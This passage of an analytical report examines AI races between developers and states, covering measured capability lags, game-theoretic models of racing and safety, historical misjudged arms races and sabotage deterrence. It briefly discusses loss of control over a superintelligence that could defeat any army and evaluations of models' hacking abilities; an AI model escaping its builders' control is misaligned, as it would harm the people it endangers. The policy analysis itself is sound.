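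At the top of the range, two years of the initial advantage would make the leader's AI seven times as good as the follower's before any feedback. Sytsma's model leaves out accidents and loss of control over AI, and in its main version AI can replace human labour completely. He notes that a gap that grows without limit in his model could instead level off at a large size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind.

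How fast the gap grows affects how much a follower can do about it. Sytsma tested a package of measures that restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research once its income reaches five times the follower's. At medium strength, the measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of the cases without a self-reinforcing technology gap, but in only 6 percent of the cases with one. Starting earlier helped, but even then the strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in only about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

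## How long leads between AI developers have lasted

Sytsma's simulations started from an assumed lead of 3 to 24 months. Several organisations have measured the real gaps between AI developers, and the figures published in 2026 run from a few weeks to about nine months. Much of this spread arises because people compare different groups of developers and measure the gap differently.

### Points and months

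One method compares two models' scores on the same date. Another measures the calendar lag, which is the number of months since the release of the earlier leading model that the follower can now match. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses both methods, with scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60, a gap of 9 points. The calendar lag was 3.4 months, the time since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level.

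If a test has become too easy, the gap in scores can be small even when the follower lags the leader by a long time. Suppose the leader's odds of solving any task are three times the follower's, and all tasks on a test are equally hard. If the follower solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1 and the leader's are 3 to 1, so the leader solves 75 percent, a gap of 25 points. On an easier test where the follower solves 97 percent, the same difference in ability puts the leader at 99 percent, a gap of only 2 points.

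CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got results like this when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 79% | 33 |
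| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% | 34 |

CAISI combined its tests into one scale of ability, on which DeepSeek was about eight months behind. To build the scale, it used a statistical method that treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions of varying difficulty. On the mathematics problems alone, DeepSeek appeared to have caught up.

A lag in months also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, because other companies had released new models, The Korea Times reported. If a follower is three months behind on each release day and releases a model every six months, its lag climbs from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. An evaluator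 who tests each model when it comes out will report a lag of three months.

### One laboratory against another

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

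A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that already led. In scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with 153.5 points. The lead then passed to GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9), Gemini 3.1 Pro (156.6), GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4). The leading model changed five times in just over five months, but the leading company changed only three times, because two of the new leaders replaced other OpenAI models.

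These steps are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 150.8 to 161.4. Errors that affect two models alike cancel when the models are compared, so their order is less uncertain than the intervals suggest, but a step of less than a point could easily be noise. Epoch AI also notes that new results for other models can shift a model's score, so a past change of lead may later appear or disappear.

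Even with perfect measurement, release dates alone could produce most of this pattern. If two equally good laboratories each release a model every 14 weeks, with their releases seven weeks apart, each new model is the best in the world until the other laboratory's next release. The lead then changes every seven weeks, although neither laboratory's research is ever ahead. A third laboratory that stayed seven months behind them would never take the lead, however often it passed between the other two.

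### Open models against closed ones

Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average three months and about 7 index points behind the frontier. From January to May 2026, they were on average four months and 8 points behind. The 90 percent confidence interval for the later gap is 7 to 11 points, so the gap in points may not have widened.

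The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and counts a closed model as matched if the open model beats it in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, better than GPT-5.1 but worse than Gemini 3 Pro. Both of those came out in November 2025, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

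In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In AISI's simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls there lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

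AISI declined to predict that the gap would stay this narrow. GLM-5.2 had matched models from February 2026, but in April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Until open models match those jumps, their lag can grow by up to a month every month. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking skills. Epoch and AISI use different methods, so the two figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

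### The United States against China

The best open models of 2026 were mostly Chinese, so it is easy to confuse this comparison with the previous one. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented AISI's figures for open models as evidence about China. But Chinese companies also have closed models, and American companies release open ones.

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI's estimates are similar. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind, and later judged in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

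The trend is less clear. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. But CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, so it at least could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well.

Comparisons of scores make the race look much closer. The Korea Times names Stanford University's AI institute, which publishes the annual AI Index, among those who thought China was erasing the American lead in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, tracks the gap on the LiveBench benchmark. The gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low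 6%* (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that it was down to 3 percent by October.

The October figure compares a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 83.4 for an Anthropic model. Converting this gap into months requires knowing when an American model first reached 81.1. If the leading models have bunched together near the top of the test, that could have been long ago. DeepSeek's model ranked only sixth, though it was just 2.3 points behind the leader.

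Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. Within hours of its launch in July 2026 it took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". (His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.)

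AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 that same month and found it well behind the best American models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). It completed an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the American models. Those models could run code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 could do so in none. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests. Kimi K3 may well have been weeks behind at everyday coding and many months behind at hacking.

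Late in November, Tom's Hardware forecast a lag of up to nine months by adding the expected effect of American restrictions to Mozilla's September estimate for open models. It also cited the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That 18-point gap is twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower in November than GLM-5.2 had in June, so the index had probably become harder.

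The firmer evidence of a slowdown is a set of delays, though it rests on anonymous sources. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until early 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Going from six months to a year between releases would raise a follower's average lag from six months to nine, even if it were still only three months behind on each release day.

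### What public scores leave out

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models because leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. On a test of writing software exploits, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21, GPT-5.5 a score of 41 and Mythos Preview a score of 57. Including Mythos Preview therefore widens the gap between GLM-5.2 and the top-scoring model from 20 points to 36.

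Followers may also hold models back, so the error in the public lag equals the difference between the two developers' delays. If the leader uses each model internally for three months before release and the follower for one, a public lag of seven months corresponds to a true lag of nine. If both wait equally long, the public lag is correct, but outsiders rarely know how long either waits.

Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with models two months old, whereas CAISI put the lag at eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

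Tests can also make open models look further behind than they are. Evaluators often run these models on rented servers, and *How far behind are open models* warns that a poor set-up there may lower the scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checked that it could reproduce the developer's own result on GPQA Diamond.

A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers may do well on the kinds of question those answers covered and worse on others, so its measured lag depends heavily on what the test covers. Even if the copied skill is genuine, the catch-up time may be much longer than the lag.

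Scores are also a poor guide to how much work a developer can get out of its models. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about the same as one of the best models has in a single attempt. Someone with enough chips can therefore make up for a weaker model by running it more times, at least where failed attempts do no harm. A follower that is short of chips can make fewer attempts, so it is weaker in practice than its scores suggest.

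Low running costs help the follower. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about 71 attempts with the Chinese model would cost as much as one with the American model. However, the Chinese model made less progress per attempt, and repeated attempts would not help it with a task beyond its ability.

### How the record fits the models

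GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, but no later model has led for even four months. From November 2025 to April 2026, the lead passed between Google and OpenAI three times. Among the leading American laboratories, then, a head start has not so far compounded in the way that some models of automated research predict. Most of these data come from years when AI did little of the research, so they are weak evidence about what happens once it does more.

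Open models never took the lead, but they advanced at about the same rate as the frontier, and the average gap grew only from 7 points to 8. Epoch's frontier rose by about 33 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If open models had advanced 20 percent more slowly than the frontier throughout, they would have lost nearly 7 points over that time, and the average gap would have grown much more.

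The catch-up equation predicts a steady gap for a weak follower that copies the leader. The gap would also be steady if the follower were just as fast as the leader but had started later. The two explanations differ on what happens when copying becomes harder, and the American measures of late 2026 may provide a test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation mainly affect the refinement of existing models for interim releases. He said limits on computing power mainly affect the long training runs behind new flagships.

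On that reasoning, the first signs point to computing power, because Z.AI released GLM-5.4, an update to an existing model, in the same month that its new flagship fell behind schedule. However, the US rule on overseas data centres took effect only on 19 November, and VOA reports that operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. One of Reuters' sources on the flagship's delay blamed it partly on better defences against distillation, according to The Business Times.

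## Whether there is a finish line, a single prize and a visible score

AI developers have so far competed by releasing one product after another, and no release has ended the contest. Many race models assume that somebody wins at a definite moment, that the winner takes the whole prize, that rivals can see each other's progress, and that they cannot interfere with each other's work. Each of these four assumptions holds for AI in some circumstances but not in others.

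### A finish line

A patent race has a clear end because once a firm holds the patent, the law bars its rivals from selling the invention for up to about 20 years, even if they were a week away from making it themselves. In models of patent races, the follower can therefore run out of time, and the players can reason backward from the last step.

No AI release has had that effect. Companies that lost the lead on Epoch AI's index kept selling and improving their products. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race needs a defined goal state, and point out that there is no "GDP race". Countries want to be richer than their rivals, but no level of output counts as winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can find only one clear goal for an AI race, a decisive strategic advantage, because a winner that dominates everyone else can stop them from catching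 up.

Some people place the finish line earlier, at the automation of AI research, because a lead might then help the leader get further ahead. But it would be hard to name the date, since AI takes over research tasks one at a time. Automating research first doesn't stop a follower from doing the same later, unless the leader uses the time in between to prevent it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine whether superintelligence would be a finish line. They argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if capability rose extremely fast and the new system could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity.

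A country may race harder if it is sure that the finish line exists. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In their model, certainty that superintelligence can be built encourages racing. With moderate uncertainty, pausing is the better choice in more situations, because neither country can be sure that racing would win anything.

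### What second place is worth

In the small race solved earlier, a second prize of 4 was enough to keep a follower from quitting. The value of second place also affects whether a country gains by taking risks to get ahead. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study this with a simple model in their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

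Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. One develops AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control over the AI.

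Suppose first place is worth 10 and second place nothing, the cost is 2, and a country that keeps its normal pace against an accelerating rival has a 20 percent chance of being first. The expected payoffs, with country 1's given first, are:

| | Country 2 keeps normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps normal pace | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

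Country 1 does better by accelerating, getting 6 instead of 5 if country 2 keeps its normal pace and 3 instead of 0 if country 2 accelerates. The same is true for country 2, so both accelerate and get 3, although each would have got 5 if both had kept their normal pace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

if its rival keeps its normal pace, and (0.5 − x)(A − B) if its rival accelerates too. The cost drops out of the second expression because a country facing an accelerating rival bears it either way. If only the value of second place changes, the gains are:

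| Value of second place | Gain from accelerating if the rival does not | Gain from accelerating if the rival does | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Always accelerate |
| 6 | −0.8 | 1.2 | Do what the rival does |
| 12 | −2.6 | −0.6 | Never accelerate |

If second place is worth 6, the countries face a coordination problem. Each expects 8 if both keep their normal pace and 6 if both accelerate, and neither country would gain in either case by changing its pace alone. A country should keep its normal pace if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will do the same.

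Second place can be worth more than first if the follower learns easily from the leader's mistakes, in which case accelerating is the wrong choice. Abraham and colleagues consider this possibility plausible and significant but leave it out of their main analysis.

People who favour racing usually believe that second place is worth very little, because the winner could dominate the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that losing is much less frightening if AI doesn't give the winner that power, since other nations could resist together and catch up later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear deterrents, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

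The countries in RAND's model start level, so the model cannot show how a lead affects the race. Roussel and colleagues include a gap and find that the countries tend to race when it is small. When it is wider, the leader sometimes pauses while the follower races. The leader fears a catastrophe and would probably win even at a slower pace, whereas the follower sees a small chance to overtake. Both can pause more easily when winning brings a smaller advantage.

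RAND's result also assumes that the danger is no greater when both countries accelerate than when only one does. Suppose, in the winner-take-all example, that the harm is still 2 if one country accelerates but 6 if both do. A country with an accelerating rival now gets 0 if it holds back and −1 if it accelerates. Each wants to accelerate only if the other does not, so each would try to convince the other that it will never slow down.

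### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing for it a bad idea. A rival might go to war to prevent such an advantage. If the builder lost control of a system that could defeat any army, the system could defeat the builder's army too. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government. In RAND's terms, the advantage that makes first place valuable also raises the cost.

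They illustrate the result with a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better reply to a rival that races, but holding back is much better if the rival holds back too. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. This coordination problem is far easier to solve than the one in the earlier example, where a country needed 60 percent confidence that its rival would hold back.

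The payoffs are only an illustration, and Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if the United States builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building looks safer. To change their minds, an agreement would have to reduce the chance that China builds it to below 10 percent, which is why Katzke and Futerman emphasize verification so heavily.

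Countries may also be able to cooperate when second place is worth nothing, if they can respond to each other during the race. But if two countries knew the race would end in its tenth year, neither would have a reason to keep an agreement that year. Keeping it in the ninth year would then bring no reward in the tenth, and so on back to the first. When nobody knows which year is the last, a country that cheats can lose the benefits of future cooperation.

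Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Suppose both countries agree to keep their normal pace, and both accelerate permanently once either cheats. In the winner-take-all example, leaving aside profits before AGI, a cheater gets 6 instead of 5 if AGI arrives in the same round, but only 3 if it arrives later. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AGI arrives within the round is more than two thirds. A round lasts as long as a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so a quick response can sustain an agreement. Profits before AGI can make an agreement easier or harder to sustain. For example, if the faster country wins more customers in the meantime, it has an additional reason to cheat.

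### Hidden progress

A follower can be scared into quitting only if it knows it is behind. In the race with hidden progress that Hopenhayn and Squintani studied, firms don't know this. Either firm can patent its invention at any moment, which ends the race and leaves the other worse off than if it had filed first. Each firm knows how good its own invention is, but it knows nothing about its rival's except that it hasn't been patented yet.

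The longer the race goes on, the more the rival has probably improved its invention, and the more likely it is to file soon. Suppose a firm has an invention worth 10, gets nothing if the rival files first, and expects another month of work to add 1. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of filing during the month, the firm expects 0.95 × 11, or 10.45, from waiting, so it should wait. If the chance is 20 percent, the firm expects only 8.8 and should file now. In equilibrium, both firms settle for less valuable inventions as time passes.

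Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the race would be shorter on average if progress were public. A firm that saw its rival about to file would file first, and the rival, expecting this, would file earlier still. Secrecy delays filing because neither firm knows how close the other is.

Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, study a race in which a firm doesn't know whether it has a rival until the rival moves and wins. In their model, competitive pressure does not move in only one direction over time. Secrecy tends to reduce how much of the prize the firms waste in competing for it.

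AI developers are somewhere between these cases. They publish test scores, but they sometimes hold back their best models. Governments also cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. A release does not end the competition the way a patent does in the model. A company that releases too early can still improve its product, and one that waits loses less than a firm that would be shut out for good.

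### The German bomb and the missile gap

Players in these models may not know how far a rival has got, but their estimates are right on average. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two cases in which Americans were badly wrong about a rival's progress. The essay relies mainly on books by the historian Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst.

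Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard and other physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would use it to build a bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a comparable effort. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany was short of materials and workers.

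The Allies did not know about this decision. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission finally found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project was then eight months from its first test, and it continued. The Germans knew just as little about the Americans. When captured German physicists heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945, some at first refused to believe it.

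The second error began after the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. That would have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

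Soviet leaders knew there was no such force, because they had decided in 1958 not to build one. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 a secret American estimate corrected it. By Ellsberg's account, the Soviet Union had four missiles and the United States had about forty. That October, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that let Khrushchev know the Americans had seen through his bluff.

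In a preemption model, a firm that appears to be far ahead scares its rival out of the race. But Khrushchev's bluff about a Soviet missile lead helped push the United States to build missiles faster. A firm that quits a patent race loses only what it has spent, whereas the United States feared a nuclear attack if it fell behind, so it could not risk quitting.

A false belief can start a race that neither side wants. In the coordination example, a country that is more than 40 percent sure its rival is accelerating should accelerate too, even if the rival is not. An announcement from the rival that it has stopped may not help. The United States announced in 1969 that it would give up its biological weapons, and it did, but the Soviet Union assumed it would cheat and, at least partly for this reason, built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

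Governments also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. *Are you really in a race?* mentions that the United States expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take a decade, when it took four years. Because the essay is about mistaken races, it cannot show how common they are. Its suggestion that the fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years is speculative, and Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew in 1939.

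There is similar disagreement about China today. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Those who think it is racing can point to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Roussel and colleagues note that he announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But this is one company's plan, and the Chinese government may have different aims.

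### Sabotage, purchase and attack

The Allies responded to the supposed German bomb by attacking German research as well as by working faster. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for German nuclear research. Germany had decided against a large bomb programme eight months earlier. The plant resumed production within months, and American bombers attacked it that November.

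In most race models, a firm can work harder or give up, but it can't slow its rival down. AI projects and their governments have ways to do this. The United States restricts China's access to chips, and a company can lobby for rules that hurt its competitors more than itself.

A leader can also buy out the follower. In the earlier two-stage race, the leader expected 60 and the follower 5. If the leader would expect more than 65 without a rival, it could pay the follower to leave and both would gain. Competition authorities may forbid such a purchase, and it does not work when the rival is another country.

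Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could prevent a dangerous race between states. If a state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals could disable the project by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking its data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The idea resembles nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate.

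The threat works only if rivals notice the project in time and are able and willing to stop it. Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work.

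The threat could become more believable later. Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By then there might be little time left to act.

A large lead can therefore be less secure than a small one. Suppose a follower values winning at 10 and losing at 0. An attack on the leader would reduce the follower's payoff by 3 and have an 80 percent chance of making the race even again. A follower with a 30 percent chance of winning expects a payoff of 3 without an attack and 1.6 with one, so it leaves the leader alone. A follower with a 5 percent chance expects 0.5 without an attack and 1.1 with one, so it attacks. The leader's chance of winning then falls from 95 percent to 59 percent, below the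 70 percent it would have had with the smaller lead.

The follower in this example attacks when its chance of winning falls below 12.5 percent. If losing were worth 6 to it instead of 0, it would never attack. A leader might therefore make itself safer by promising its rival a share of the benefits, provided the rival believed the promise.

Katzke and Futerman argue that better security does not remove the problem. If spying works, America's rivals can keep up with an American superintelligence project, and if security stops the spying, they may attack the project. Putting all the work in a few well-guarded places would also make it easier to destroy in a single strike. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no need to race against them. The United States might hide its progress, which they consider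 unlikely for a project that needs so much power and equipment. Or rivals might think they could still win, but the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly went to war. Players risk nothing by starting a war in a game, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do.

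### Which results survive

Without a finish line, the catch-up equation still applies, but the leader can no longer count on the follower running out of time. Hörner's model of an endless race shows that rivals don't necessarily work hardest when they are close.

If second place is valuable, a follower with no hope of winning may continue, and a country has less reason to take risks to be first. A firm's effort still depends on how much a success would add to what it already expects, as Grossman and Shapiro argued.

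When rival projects cannot see each other's progress, a small head start no longer makes the follower quit immediately, because the follower cannot tell that it is behind. Projects still fear being beaten, and that fear can affect even a project with no serious rival.

If rivals can interfere with each other, the most basic result, that a larger lead makes the leader more likely to win, is reliable only while the follower prefers racing to attacking. The point at which the follower would rather attack depends on how much it fears losing, which no measure of AI capability can show.

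## How a lead changes the risks rivals take

Fear of losing can also make a project less careful with its own technology. In RAND's model, two countries tied in the race could speed up by neglecting safety. When one project is ahead, the size of its lead affects how much risk each side takes.

### Caution and the size of the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from the range between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

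Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the second team can win only by dropping its own caution just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is at most s(1 − e), which simplifies to

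s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes no more risk than it must, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. Capability and caution are measured in the same units here, so a capability gap of 1 helps a team in the race as much as dropping every precaution.

| Leader's gap to the second team | Risk of disaster if enmity is 1 | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
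| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The closest races are the most dangerous in this model. Two evenly matched teams drop all their precautions even if they dislike each other only slightly, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other. Real projects seem unlikely to go that far. The result depends on assuming that even the smallest advantage guarantees a win.

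### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk before anyone knows how large the gap will be. For capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
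| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams are more dangerous because each has less to lose by being less cautious. Suppose enmity is 1 and teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If one of two completely safe teams cuts its caution by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points, a gain of 0.05. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now faces a 10 percent risk of disaster, a loss of 0.05, so it gains nothing overall. With five teams the gain is still 0.05, but the loss is only 0.02, because the team would have won only a fifth of the time.

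Information about capability adds to the danger because it lets teams judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by being careless, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to skimp on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That case fits less well now that developers publish test scores.

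Adding teams can also lower the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add luck to the model. A higher score now improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter m, the *decisiveness* of the race, sets how much a higher score helps. With two teams, a lead of k in the score multiplies the leader's odds of winning by exp(mk). In a simulated example, they find that public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. When m is 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent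 of the time.

When luck matters more than this, public knowledge makes the race safer. Teams that learn they are far apart become more careful, because cutting corners would hardly change the result. Teams that know only their own capability can never rule out a close rival. However, the example's values for capability and enmity favour this reversal. With those values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49 percent whether capabilities are public or private, so public knowledge was not appreciably riskier to begin with.

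Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. Suppose the winner's caution is 0.6 and the loser's is 0.3. The risk is 40 percent if only the winner's caution counts and 55 percent if both teams' caution counts equally, before either team reacts to the change. The researchers find that teams become less careful when safety depends on everyone's efforts, because each can rely partly on the other's precautions. If teams with an enmity of 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, giving the loser's precautions equal weight halves both teams' caution.

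### When the follower can gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states learn about a dangerous technology, each moving through three levels of knowledge. In every period, each state has the same chance of reaching its next level, so a follower may catch up or overtake. A state can wait, or it can try to use the technology to win a lasting advantage. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

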